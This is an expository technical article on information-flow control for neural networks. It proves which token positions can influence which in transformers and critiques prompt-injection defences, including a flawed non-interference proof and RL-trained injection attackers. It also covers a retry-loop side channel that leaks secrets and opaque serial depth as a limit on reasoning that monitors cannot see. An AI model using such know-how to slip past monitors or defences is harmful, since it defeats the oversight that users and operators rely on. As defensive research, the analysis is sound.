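# Architectural limits on information flow as a basis for checkable safety guarantees in neural networks

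## What it means to restrict information flow, and what can then be checked

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with which sources in a computing system may influence which destinations. Its founding papers, from the 1970s, concern shared military computers, on which a program with access to a secret file might copy the contents to a place where an uncleared user could read them. Neural networks raise a similar problem. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan et al., 2023) points out that any part of the training data can affect an ordinary trained model's output. Within a single run, any part of the input can generally affect the output too. However, an engineer can build a network in which certain parts have no connection to certain others. An outsider who knows the wiring can then draw some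 conclusions about the model's behaviour without having to interpret the trained weights. The sections below cover how far those conclusions reach and how much capability the model loses without the missing connections.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each position in the sequence a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction to every vector and adds it on. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and earlier parts of the network pass their results to later parts through it.

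Attention moves information between positions. In simplified form, an attention step at position i computes

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a matrix of trained weights that determines what gets copied, and αᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position i reads from position j. The network computes the αᵢⱼ for each input by comparing the vectors, and for each i they add up to 1. An attention mask forces chosen αᵢⱼ to zero. Models that generate text already have a mask that lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward network, reads the vector at a single position and writes back to the same position.

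Some transformers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router, a small function that uses the vector to select the few experts that will run. Some systems also keep a memory outside the weights, usually a store of documents that software searches at run time, adding what it finds to the model's input. Ordinary file permissions can restrict access to such a store, but not to what the weights learned from a particular source, because standard training blends all sources into the same numbers.

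### Secrecy, integrity and labels

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the study of secure computers a mathematical basis, and the rule that bears their names is still the standard statement of secrecy. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, puts it in clean notation. Write λ for the secrecy label of a program or a file. Then:

- a program may read a file only if λ(program) ≥ λ(file);
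- a program may write to a file only if λ(program) ≤ λ(file).

The ban on writing downwards is less obvious than the ban on reading upwards, and Sandhu justifies it with an example involving three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but keeps Harry out. Dick edits the file with a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry may open. Harry can now read the contents, although nobody has violated a permission. If Tom and Dick work at the Secret level and Harry does not, the two-part rule prevents this, because an editor that can read the Secret file cannot write to anything below Secret. The rule works without any knowledge of what the editor does. Sandhu reasons that one must assume a program passes information along wherever it could. The same assumption is natural for a neural network, because nobody can fully read its inner workings.

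Real systems need exceptions. In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) exempted "trustworthy" programs from the ban on writing to lower security levels, provided someone first demonstrates that the program will not cause the leak the ban is meant to prevent.

The secrecy rule also allows an unclassified program to overwrite a secret file. The Biba rule prevents this by reversing the inequalities. Under the strict policy in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. Sandhu observes that the two rules are not fundamentally different, since a system that enforces one can enforce the other after a relabelling. In an AI system, however, they serve different purposes. The secrecy rule keeps a confidential document from reaching the wrong reader, and the integrity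 rule keeps a stranger's web page from influencing a bank transfer. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies both rules to AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) generalised the labels. The model has a finite set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and a join operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from A and B. In one example, the classes are sets of topics drawn from medical, financial and criminal records. Joining {medical} with {financial} gives {medical, financial}, and information may flow only to a place whose label includes all of the information's topics. Under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least class above both. An assignment b := f(a₁, …, aₙ) is secure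 if the join of the labels of a₁ to aₙ may flow to the label of b. Because the relation is transitive, a sequence of individually secure operations is also secure.

Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", run when b is not zero. Afterwards, anyone who sees b can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow, in contrast to the explicit flow of an assignment. A router in a neural network can have the same effect. Tiwari and colleagues note that when a router has been trained on all the data, its choice of experts can leak information about data the user isn't allowed to see.

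Every layer of an ordinary transformer adds to the same residual stream, so the label of the sum is Denning's join of the labels of everything added. After a few layers of unrestricted attention, every position has the label of the most sensitive input that could have reached it. Enforcing labels alone would therefore block nearly every output, so a useful guarantee requires removing connections before the sums take place.

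### Non-interference

Labels are a means of securing a property of the whole system. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the goal as an end-to-end policy under which an attacker who observes the output cannot infer the secret input. They add that access control and encryption do not directly address this goal.

Restricted information flow is usually defined formally as non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that receives a sequence of actions from several users. The machine is secure if deleting every action by users who must not influence a given observer never changes the output that observer gets, whatever the sequence or observation.

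For a single deterministic program C, Tiwari and colleagues give the traditional definition in terms of memory. Let D₁ =ₗ D₁′ mean that two memory states agree on everything public, and let (C, D₁) ⇓ D₂ mean that C, started in D₁, finishes in D₂. Then C satisfies non-interference if

∀ D₁, D₁′: D₁ =ₗ D₁′ ∧ (C, D₁) ⇓ D₂ ∧ (C, D₁′) ⇓ D₂′ ⇒ D₂ =ₗ D₂′

This means that changing only the secrets at the start never changes anything public at the end. Here is how that condition applies to some short programs with one secret variable s and one public variable p.

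| Program | Non-interference? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p := p + 1 | yes | s plays no part |
| s := s + p | yes | public information may flow into a secret |
| p := s | no | explicit flow |
| if s = 0 then p := 1 | no | implicit flow, visible when p starts at 0 |
| p := s − s | yes | the result is 0 whatever s is |
| while s = 1 do nothing | yes, by this formula | the formula compares only runs that finish |

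A check in Denning's style would reject p := s − s, because it joins labels without regard to what the function computes. Such a check is conservative, so it rejects some programs that leak nothing. The endless loop in the table shows a weakness in the definition itself. An observer who sees that the program has hung learns that s = 1. Many security theorems allow this leak because it reveals about one bit per run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how such leaks can add up in CaMeL, a system that tracks information flow around a language model. The tracking ran inside an ordinary retry loop that was not itself tracked, so an attacker could learn on each attempt whether the security policy had blocked the run, and recover an entire secret one bit at a time.

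Non-interference is a property of pairs of runs, which makes it awkward to establish by observation. Rushby gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces the task to three conditions on single steps. States that look alike to an observer must give that observer the same output, and they must still look alike after the same action. An action from a forbidden source must leave the observer's view unchanged. Induction then extends the result to sequences of any length. An argument about a network of many layers can take the same form, with a layer in place of an action.

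Most useful systems need some information to flow between the parts they separate. Rushby's example is an encryption device in which message bodies pass from the "red" side to the "black" side through a cipher. The headers, which the network must be able to read, go around the cipher through a bypass. Red therefore influences black, which violates ordinary non-interference, and Rushby proves results for a weaker property that requires this influence to pass through the cipher or the bypass. He leaves specifying what those two components must do as a separate problem. A faulty bypass that let message bodies through as headers would still satisfy the weaker property. Any architecture that permits a channel between separated parts has the same problem.

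### Three grades of claim

Claims about separation in neural networks differ a good deal in strength, and a toy network is enough to show how. It has a public input p and a secret input s, both between 0 and 1, and computes

u = max(0, a·p)  
v = max(0, b·p + d·s + e)  
y = u + c·v

where a, b, c, d and e are weights. Non-interference here means that y(p, s) = y(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

Suppose the builder leaves out the connection from s to v, so that d is zero and training cannot change it. Then s does not appear in the formula for y, so the property holds for every value of a, b, c and e. This is a structural guarantee. An outsider can check it from the wiring diagram, and further training cannot break it.

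Suppose instead that the connection exists and that training has produced b = 1, d = 1 and e = −3. The sum inside v is then at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so v is always zero and s again has no effect. This proof is a certificate. It holds only for these weights and this range of inputs, and further training that moved e to −1 would void it. Further training could likewise void a proof that relies on d happening to be zero. A certificate can also limit the influence of s without ruling it out. If e is −1 and c is positive, the same arithmetic shows that changing s moves y by at most c.

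Now let e be −1.999 and c be 1,000, and suppose a tester who cannot see the weights tries 10,000 random pairs of inputs, each time comparing y with its value when s is zero. The secret matters only when p + s exceeds 1.999, which happens for about one random pair in two million. The tester therefore has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of finding any difference, although the secret can shift y by as much as 1 for the right inputs. The tester can report measured isolation, meaning separation that is supported by experiments but not proved. More tests would strengthen the evidence for inputs like the ones tried, but would give little assurance against an adversary who searches for inputs where the secret affects y.

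A higher grade of claim is not necessarily more useful. Structural guarantees tend to concern simple facts about influence, while much of what people want to know about a large model can so far only be measured.

### From "cannot influence" to "behaves safely"

A proof that A cannot influence B does not establish what B will do. A medical model with no access to a patient's name may still recommend the wrong dose. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* states that a system with integrity keeps to its code of behaviour, but that someone has to determine separately, beforehand, whether the code is good. Girrens and Wang likewise exclude from their agent's guarantees any alignment failures that arise independently of information flow.

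The broad claim follows from the narrow one only if three conditions hold. First, the specification must correctly state which influences would be harmful and what the system must do with the rest. Second, the labels must be correct. If an employee pastes a secret memo into a file marked public, the policy permits every flow from that file and the memo gets out. Third, the trusted base, meaning everything the guarantee depends on, must work correctly. According to the 1977 integrity report, the mechanism that enforces a policy must check every access, be protected from unauthorised changes, and behave in a way that provably matches the policy. Denning adds that a language implementation that leaves array bounds unchecked, or a hardware fault, can break the guarantee for a certified program. For a neural network, the trusted base includes the code that builds the masks, the compiler and the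 software that serves the model to users.

Some information flows are outside the model, so the lattice rules do not restrict them. In Sandhu's example, a secret program uses a large amount of memory, and a public program detects this by requesting memory itself. Security researchers call such a route a covert channel. According to Sandhu, it can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit it.

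These old distinctions have become pressing because some researchers want AI systems that come with proofs. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. The main objection is that nobody knows how to write "causes no harm" as a specification that a verifier can use.

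A small version of this objection arose in computer security in 1985. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* examined a theorem that others had offered as a reason for confidence in the Bell–LaPadula model. McLean reversed the model's rule on writing, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and then proved the same theorem for the altered model. The theorem shows only that a system stays "secure" if it starts in a "secure" state and never takes a step that breaks the definition, whatever "secure" has been defined to mean. An information-flow property can also be defined wrongly, but its specification can be as short as a list of sources and the outputs they must not reach, which an outsider can read and dispute.

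## Proofs about which positions can influence which

For a transformer, the sources and outputs on such a list can be positions in the text. For example, a bank might require that no token from a web page affect the token that confirms a payment. Normally only attention moves information between positions, so an outsider with every layer's attention mask can calculate which inputs could reach which outputs.

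### The reachability theorem

Let Aₙ(t) be the set of positions that position t may read in layer n. Let Rₙ(t) be the set of positions whose input tokens could have affected the vector at t by the end of that layer. Before the first layer, the vector at t depends only on the token there and on its place in the sequence, so

R₀(t) = {t}

Each layer then passes on whatever has already reached the positions that t reads:

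Rₙ(t) = Rₙ₋₁(t) ∪ ⋃ Rₙ₋₁(s), where s runs over Aₙ(t)

The term Rₙ₋₁(t) appears because the residual stream keeps the old vector at t and adds to it. The theorem is that a network with N layers, whatever its weights, computes the same final vector at t for any two inputs that have the same tokens at every position in R_N(t).

The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, the two inputs have the same token at the same position t, so their vectors at t are equal. Suppose the claim holds for every position after n − 1 layers, and take two inputs that agree on Rₙ(t). They also agree on its subsets Rₙ₋₁(t) and Rₙ₋₁(s), for each s that t reads in layer n. By assumption, their vectors at t and at every such s are therefore equal after n − 1 layers. Layer n computes the new vector at t from these vectors alone. A blocked position gets a score of −∞ before the softmax, the step that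 turns scores into attention weights. Since e^(−∞) = 0, the blocked position adds nothing to the weighted sum or to the total by which the softmax divides. The feed-forward network and the normalisation steps work on one position at a time. The new vectors at t are therefore equal, which completes the induction.

The set R_N(t) is an upper limit on influence. Training may leave an allowed connection unused, for instance by setting V to zero, but no choice of weights can give influence to a position outside the set.

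The theorem depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The two inputs it compares must have the same mask, so the mask must not depend on the content of the blocked tokens. The inputs must also have the same length. If a longer web page moves the answer from position 500 to position 900, the position information used to compute the answer may change, and the answer can then depend on the length of the blocked page. Any random numbers must be the same in both runs, and no other step may mix information between positions. Some mixture-of-experts models break this last condition by limiting how many tokens each expert accepts at a time, so a token in the blocked text can displace one elsewhere. A bug in the code that builds the mask would also void the result.

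### Direct and indirect paths

Consider a sequence of four positions: a system prompt S (the operator's instructions to the model), a web page W, an intermediate token M and an answer A. A real prompt or page would take up many positions, but the argument would be the same. In ordinary causal order, each position can read itself and everything before it. Suppose an engineer also blocks A from reading W and uses the resulting mask in every layer. The recursion then gives the following sets.

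| Position | May read | Reached by, after one layer | Reached by, after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | S | S |
| W | S, W | S, W | S, W |
| M | S, W, M | S, W, M | S, W, M |
| A | S, M, A | S, M, A | S, W, M, A |

After two layers, the set of positions that can influence the answer again includes the page. In the first layer, M copies α·V x_W from the page into its own vector. In the second, A copies α′·V′ x_M from M, which includes α′α·V′V x_W. If the attention weights α and α′ are both one half, the page's contribution to the answer is scaled by a quarter. Real models have dozens of layers and many such routes.

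Blocking M from reading W as well removes the path, and the answer's set stays at {S, M, A} at any depth, provided the token at M is given in advance. When a model generates text, it chooses each token from the final vector at the previous position. If M is the first generated token, the model chooses it from the vector at W, which has read the page. M might then be "yes" for one page and "no" for another, and A can read that token. For a generated position, the recursion must therefore start from R₀(t) = R_N(t − 1) instead of {t}. One remedy is to put a fixed marker between the page and the generated text and block the marker from reading the page too.

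Blocking the direct path is enough if every layer uses the same mask and that mask is transitive, meaning that whenever t may read s and s may read r, t may also read r. Rₙ(t) then never grows beyond t and the positions that t may read directly. The mask in the table is not transitive, because A may read M and M may read W, but A may not read W. Masks that compare security labels are transitive, for the same reason that Denning's secure steps could be chained together.

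Engineers sometimes need to prevent one position from influencing another for reasons unrelated to security. *LEAP* (2026) describes a way to speed up diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel. The method appends candidate tokens for several positions, along with a probe for each position that must read the candidates for the other positions but not its own. If candidates could read one another, information about a position's own candidate could reach its probe through another candidate. The attention mask prevents this by letting each candidate read only the original text and itself. The original text cannot read anything the method appends, so the original computation is unchanged.

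### Blocks, windows and a limit on guessing

A simple mask divides the sequence into fixed blocks and lets each position read only itself and earlier positions in its block. The same limit applies to every position it reads, so by induction over layers, no token from before the block can influence a position in it, however many layers the network has.

A sliding window guarantees much less, although it looks similar. Each position attends to itself and the w − 1 positions before it, so each layer can carry information another w − 1 positions forward. With a window of 1,024 positions and 24 layers, a token can influence the vector 24,552 positions later, even though no position attends more than 1,023 positions back in any one layer. Many models combine such local layers with a few that attend to all earlier positions, mainly to save computation. A single unrestricted layer is enough to let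 every earlier position influence a later one.

The block mask also limits what anyone can learn from the output. Suppose a secret Y is drawn at random from K equally likely labels and written only in the last position of one block. Suppose also that everything in the next block is independent of Y, and that the model is asked at the start of that block to guess Y. By the theorem, the model's output distribution is the same for every value of Y, so its guess is independent of Y and correct with probability at most 1/K. For a random four-digit PIN, this limit is 1 in 10,000, and neither better training nor a different wording of the question can raise it.

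The same reasoning limits how confident the model can usefully be. If it assigns probability q(k) to label k, its average logarithmic loss is

−(1/K) Σ log q(k) ≥ log K

with equality only when it gives every label the probability 1/K.

The independence condition matters in practice because unblocked text can contain clues to a secret. If a patient's diagnosis appears in a blocked file but the unblocked text lists the patient's medicines, a model can often guess the diagnosis far better than chance, even though the mask has leaked nothing. Adding one connection across the block boundary makes it possible for a model to copy the secret, but the model still has to learn to do so.

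### Removing only the direct path

Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, gives a practical case of an indirect path. Users would like this text to show how the model arrived at its answer, but the answer tokens can also read the question directly and may bypass the reasoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to prevent this with fine-tuning and a mask that blocks answer tokens from reading the question in every layer and attention head. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.)

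They write Z for the question, X for the written reasoning and Y for the answer. Their goal is p(y | z, x) = p(y | x), which means that once the reasoning text is fixed, the question makes no further difference. What they prove about the mask is

p(y | z, h_X) = p(y | h_X)

where h_X stands for the internal vectors at the reasoning positions. The model computed those vectors while reading the question, so two different questions followed by word-for-word identical reasoning generally give different h_X. In the terms of the example above, the reasoning is M, and Z is in the answer's set after two layers. Wang and colleagues state this limit themselves: the mask does not remove information about the question that the reasoning vectors already hold.

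In a test that bears on the indirect path, they keep the reasoning text, replace the question, and count how often the answer changes. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the answer changed in 35.8% of cases for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 1.8% with the mask alone, and 0.2% with both mask and fine-tuning. Accuracy was slightly higher with the method, at 94.4% compared with 92.2% without it. However, the mask left the answer options readable, so even the direct path was only partly closed.

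On StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions, the results were the opposite. The main experiment masked only 80% of the question's tokens, because a model needs to know which statement it is judging. Swapping the question changed 48.0% of answers, compared with 38.2% for the original model. In a further test on the fine-tuned model, the share of answers that changed rose from 22.6% with no masking to 65.0% with the whole question masked. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the model struggling to judge a statement it can no longer read. Random guessing and sampling noise probably contributed. But two independent draws from the same true/false distribution differ at most half the time, so noise alone would not explain 65% unless some outputs were neither true nor false. The result suggests that the question still affected the answer through the reasoning vectors.

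A stricter alternative is to delete the question after the model has written its reasoning and recompute the vectors from the reasoning text. This removes the route through h_X, so the question can influence the answer only through words that a person can read. Wang and colleagues tried this on ARC-Easy and got 93.8% accuracy, nearly the same as with the mask. Yet swapping the question changed 20.2% of answers, compared with 0.2% with the mask. The deleted question could not have caused these changes, so they presumably came from random sampling or from something left in the prompt, such as the answer options. The share of changed answers is therefore a poor guide to which paths are open, and here the mask scored better despite its weaker structural guarantee.

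Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, address both paths in a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other document that a model will read. The application labels every token by its source, and the model adds a negative number −δ to the attention score whenever generated text or the user's text attends to untrusted content. Covering the user's text matters because it could otherwise carry that content to the answer, as M does in the example. Because δ is finite, a high enough raw score can cancel the penalty. A penalty of 10 multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by about 1/22,000, but a token whose raw score is 10 points higher offsets this. The penalty is also a trained parameter, so later training can change it. Zhang and colleagues call the separation an architectural guarantee, but they have measured the isolation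 rather than proved it, since the reachability theorem requires a score of −∞.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) does use −∞, and presents Contextual Integrity Verification, a defence with a non-interference proof. It works on existing models without retraining. It gives each token a trust score based on its source, for example 100 for the system prompt, 80 for the user and 20 for a web page. A cryptographic tag protects each score so that an attacker cannot change it unnoticed, though the tag does not show that the application chose the right score. An attention mask then compares the scores.

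In tests on Llama-3-8B, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 54% to 0% on a set of 100 prompts, and from 48% to 0% on a set of 246. On ten benign tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. Latency rose by 109%, from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds per query. Three existing filters let through 16% to 28% of the 100 attacks.

The theorem concerns two positions p and q, where p has lower trust than q. It states that the final vector at q does not depend on the input at p:

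if T_p < T_q, then ∂H_q/∂e_p = 0

This is the Biba integrity rule, applied to positions. To enforce it, the mask would have to stop q from reading p. The mask that Gupta prints is

0 if T_i ≥ T_j, and −∞ if T_i < T_j

where i is the position that reads and j is the position it reads from. Under this mask, a token may read anything whose trust is equal to or lower than its own. A user's message that comes after a web page can read the page, since 80 ≥ 20. One layer then adds α·V x_p to the vector at q, and for most weights the derivative is not zero. The printed mask therefore does not enforce the printed theorem. What it enforces is the secrecy rule's ban on reading upwards.

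The slip is in the induction step. The proof correctly uses the fact that the mask gives α_pq = 0, which means that p cannot read q. But the next claim, that nothing flows from p to q, would require α_qp = 0. A few lines later, the proof relies on the assumption that q depends only on positions with trust at least as high as its own, which is the opposite of what the mask allows.

Reversing the inequality repairs the theorem. Each position then reads only from positions of equal or higher trust. That relation is transitive, so the result follows from the reachability theorem. But the repaired theorem protects very little in an ordinary conversation. In Gupta's example of a web attack, the system prompt comes first, followed by the user's question, the web page, and the answer. Generated tokens receive the lowest trust score seen so far, so the answer gets the web page's score of 20.

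| Mask | User's question may read | Web page may read | Answer may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal order alone | system, question | system, question, page | everything |
| Causal order and the printed mask | question | page | page, answer |
| Causal order and the reversed mask | system, question | system, question, page | everything |

The reversed mask blocks only attention that causal order already blocks. As Zhang and colleagues note of their own design, positions in a system prompt that comes first cannot attend to untrusted text that comes later, with or without a defence. The repaired theorem would add a guarantee only where trusted text follows untrusted text, as when the user sends a second message after the model has processed a page. Even then, it would protect only the vectors at the user's message. It would not restrict what may influence the answer, because the answer has the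 lowest trust level.

The printed mask does change the computation, but harmfully, because the answer can read the attacker's page but not the system prompt or the user's question. In a conversation without a web page, the answer gets the user's score of 80 and can read the question but not the system prompt. This would stop a user from extracting a secret system prompt, and might account for some of the 0% results, but it would also stop the system prompt from working. The reversed mask leaves the model's computation unchanged whenever trust falls from each part of the prompt to the next, so attacks in such prompts should succeed as often as they do with no defence. Yet Gupta reports 0% for the mask alone, without the optional component that scales down some updates, so the theorem cannot explain that figure.

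Gupta describes replacing the model's "20 decoder layers", but Llama-3-8B has 32. If 20 is not a misprint, 12 layers ran without the mask, and one such layer is enough to let every earlier token reach the answer.

The test results are still measurements. With no successes in 100 independent trials, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 1.2% with no successes in 246.

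### Answers that have to use untrusted text

A model can summarise a web page only if the page is in the answer's reachable set. The theorem then places no limit on how the page affects the answer, so the model may summarise a hidden instruction or carry it out. The mask can't separate facts from instructions when they occupy the same positions, because it only decides which positions can read which others.

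A finer mask would need someone to label the harmful words first. Zhang and colleagues do this in their training data by inserting an attack into an otherwise permitted document and labelling only the attack as untrusted. A newly downloaded page has no such labels. For deployment, Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling all external content as untrusted unless there is a structural reason to trust it, but the model would then suppress the useful parts of the page along with the attack.

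A mask proof can still protect particular outputs. In the earlier bank example, the model could write the recipient and the amount before any software loads the page. Causal order then keeps the page from influencing those tokens, so the page cannot affect the payment as long as the software executes exactly what the model wrote. The later summary may still be false or malicious. The payment also cannot depend on anything in the page, so this method cannot be used to pay an invoice whose amount appears only there.

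For text that the model must read to produce its answer, the available evidence is experimental. ASIDE marks untrusted tokens by rotating their starting vectors, which leaves every path open. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the paths open, but trains the model to use some of them less. It classifies text as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, and gives each attention head a gate for every combination of reading and source text. Each gate multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by a number between 0 and 1, so one head can nearly ignore untrusted text while another reads it normally. The gates never reach exactly zero, so the reachable sets are the same as in the original model.

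The method adds only 46,080 trained numbers to Llama-3.3-70B and slightly reduces capability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the score with five worked examples in the prompt fell from 56.3% to 54.8%. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

Shilov and colleagues also show that a fixed list of attacks can reveal little about how vulnerable a model is. The standard prompts of InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train other language models to rewrite the prompts, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the same undefended model. The gates reduced the highest success rate to 10%, and for Llama-3.3-70B they reduced it from 99% to 1%. They were less effective against an attacker with access to the weights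 of GPT-OSS-20B, who used an automated search to tune an attack against them. This attack reached a 50% success rate, with about three times the computation needed to reach that rate without the gates.

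## Proofs about how much a model can compute between written words

Each layer of a transformer receives only what the layer below it produced, at the same position or at earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 20 can therefore reach layer 21 and above, but attention cannot carry it back to layer 5. It can return to lower layers only through the text, when the last layer chooses a token, the software appends it, and the first layer reads it at the next position. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a computation with more steps in a row than the layers can supply must therefore pass partly through words, where a person or a monitoring program has a chance of catching a harmful plan.

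The limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the total work. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but a machine with enough adders can finish in ten rounds by summing the numbers in pairs, then summing the results in pairs, and so on. A transformer likewise performs a huge number of operations for each token in relatively few rounds.

There is a proof that written steps add computing power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing about r(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. For any reasonable r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, they prove

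CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

which means that a slightly larger allowance of written steps always brings some new problems within reach. The proof starts from earlier results that compare transformers with ordinary computers. A transformer that writes t tokens can do whatever a computer does in t steps, and a computer can imitate that transformer in about t³ steps. Since computers provably solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, a transformer with t⁹ tokens must solve more than one with t. Le and colleagues then narrow the gap by padding inputs with dummy symbols. If two neighbouring classes were equal, padding would extend the equality to larger and larger exponents until it contradicted the t⁹ result. The theorem applies to idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It doesn't identify which everyday tasks need written steps, or how many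 a particular model can do without.

### Opaque serial depth

To put a number on particular models, one could count their layers, but it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unusual design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. Their circuits consist of gates that each do one simple thing, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, taking the larger of two, or applying a function like the exponential to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a network f with weights θ is then

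Depth(f_θ) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f_θ

provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. This condition excludes circuits that merely store the answer to every possible input in a gigantic table.

An analyst next marks the points in the computation that people can interpret. In a language model, these are normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any stretch of computation between marked points. In an ordinary transformer, the deepest stretch is the computation that produces one token when the text has reached its maximum length.

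Nobody has a practical way to find the exact minimum depth, because that would require ruling out every shallower circuit. An upper bound is much easier to get, because the network's code already describes one circuit and the minimum cannot exceed that circuit's depth. An upper bound is also what a safety argument needs, since it limits how long a chain of unwritten steps could be. The bound is a structural guarantee because it depends only on the wiring.

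Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends by replacing negative values with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and removes negative values (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights simultaneously (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and removes negative values (1 step), for a depth of 4.
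- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add one round to each of the two sums and raise the bound to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. In large networks too, adding layers increases depth much faster than adding width does.

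For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the same method gives a depth bound of 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Only four layers attend to the whole text, and each sums T numbers twice, once in the softmax and once in the weighted sum of vectors, which accounts for the 8. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and accepts about 128,000 tokens, it is 11,662. The larger model has roughly 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

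### How the depth grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows in designs that pass more information along without words. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the length of each vector, T the number of tokens, and C the number of reasoning steps. The last column gives an example with L = 60, D = 4,096, T = 131,072 and C = 10,000, but it leaves out constant factors and so shows only the rough scale.

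| Design | What bypasses the text | Growth of opaque serial depth | Size relative to the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | vectors, moving only to higher layers | L(log T + log D) | 1 |
| Recurrent network | a running state, updated at every position | (L + T) log D | about 900 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | the final vector, fed back to the first layer | L·C(log T + log D) | 10,000 |
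| Persistent opaque memory | vectors saved and reread in later conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D | unlimited |

In a recurrent network, the state at each position depends on the state before it, so a chain of computation can run through the whole text without passing through a written word. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so it can pass through all its layers thousands of times before it writes anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume here that nobody can interpret the intermediate vectors. A model with a persistent memory that stores vectors can load one from an earlier conversation, process it further and save the result, so the chain has no fixed end. A memory that stores readable text adds no opaque depth.

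They also compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its weights for every token. They wrote a program that computes depth bounds from a model's code in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active weights, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts design had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and its full text length. By the hand formulas, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only about 200 steps. The number of layers matters much more. With 28 layers and the same depth per layer, Gemma's bound would be about 6,600, so layer count alone explains roughly two thirds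 of the gap. Experts don't remove steps by themselves, but they let a developer add weights side by side instead of stacking more layers.

### Which words count as a bottleneck

All these figures depend on which points the analyst treats as interpretable. If a model reasoned in invented symbols, for example, a careless analyst might count each symbol as a word and report a low depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more exact rule. A point in the computation is "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

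- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, by imitating examples in pretraining.
- Its outputs there are only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose.
- Nobody has altered the model to read those tokens as some other kind of data.

Training also must not treat the tokens as numbers to be tuned for the layers that read them, because this could give the tokens meanings that no reader would guess. The condition about other kinds of data prevents a workaround in which a developer trains one network to turn a model's internal vector into a page of English and another to turn the page back into the vector. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the page would simply encode the vector, whatever its sentences appeared to mean.

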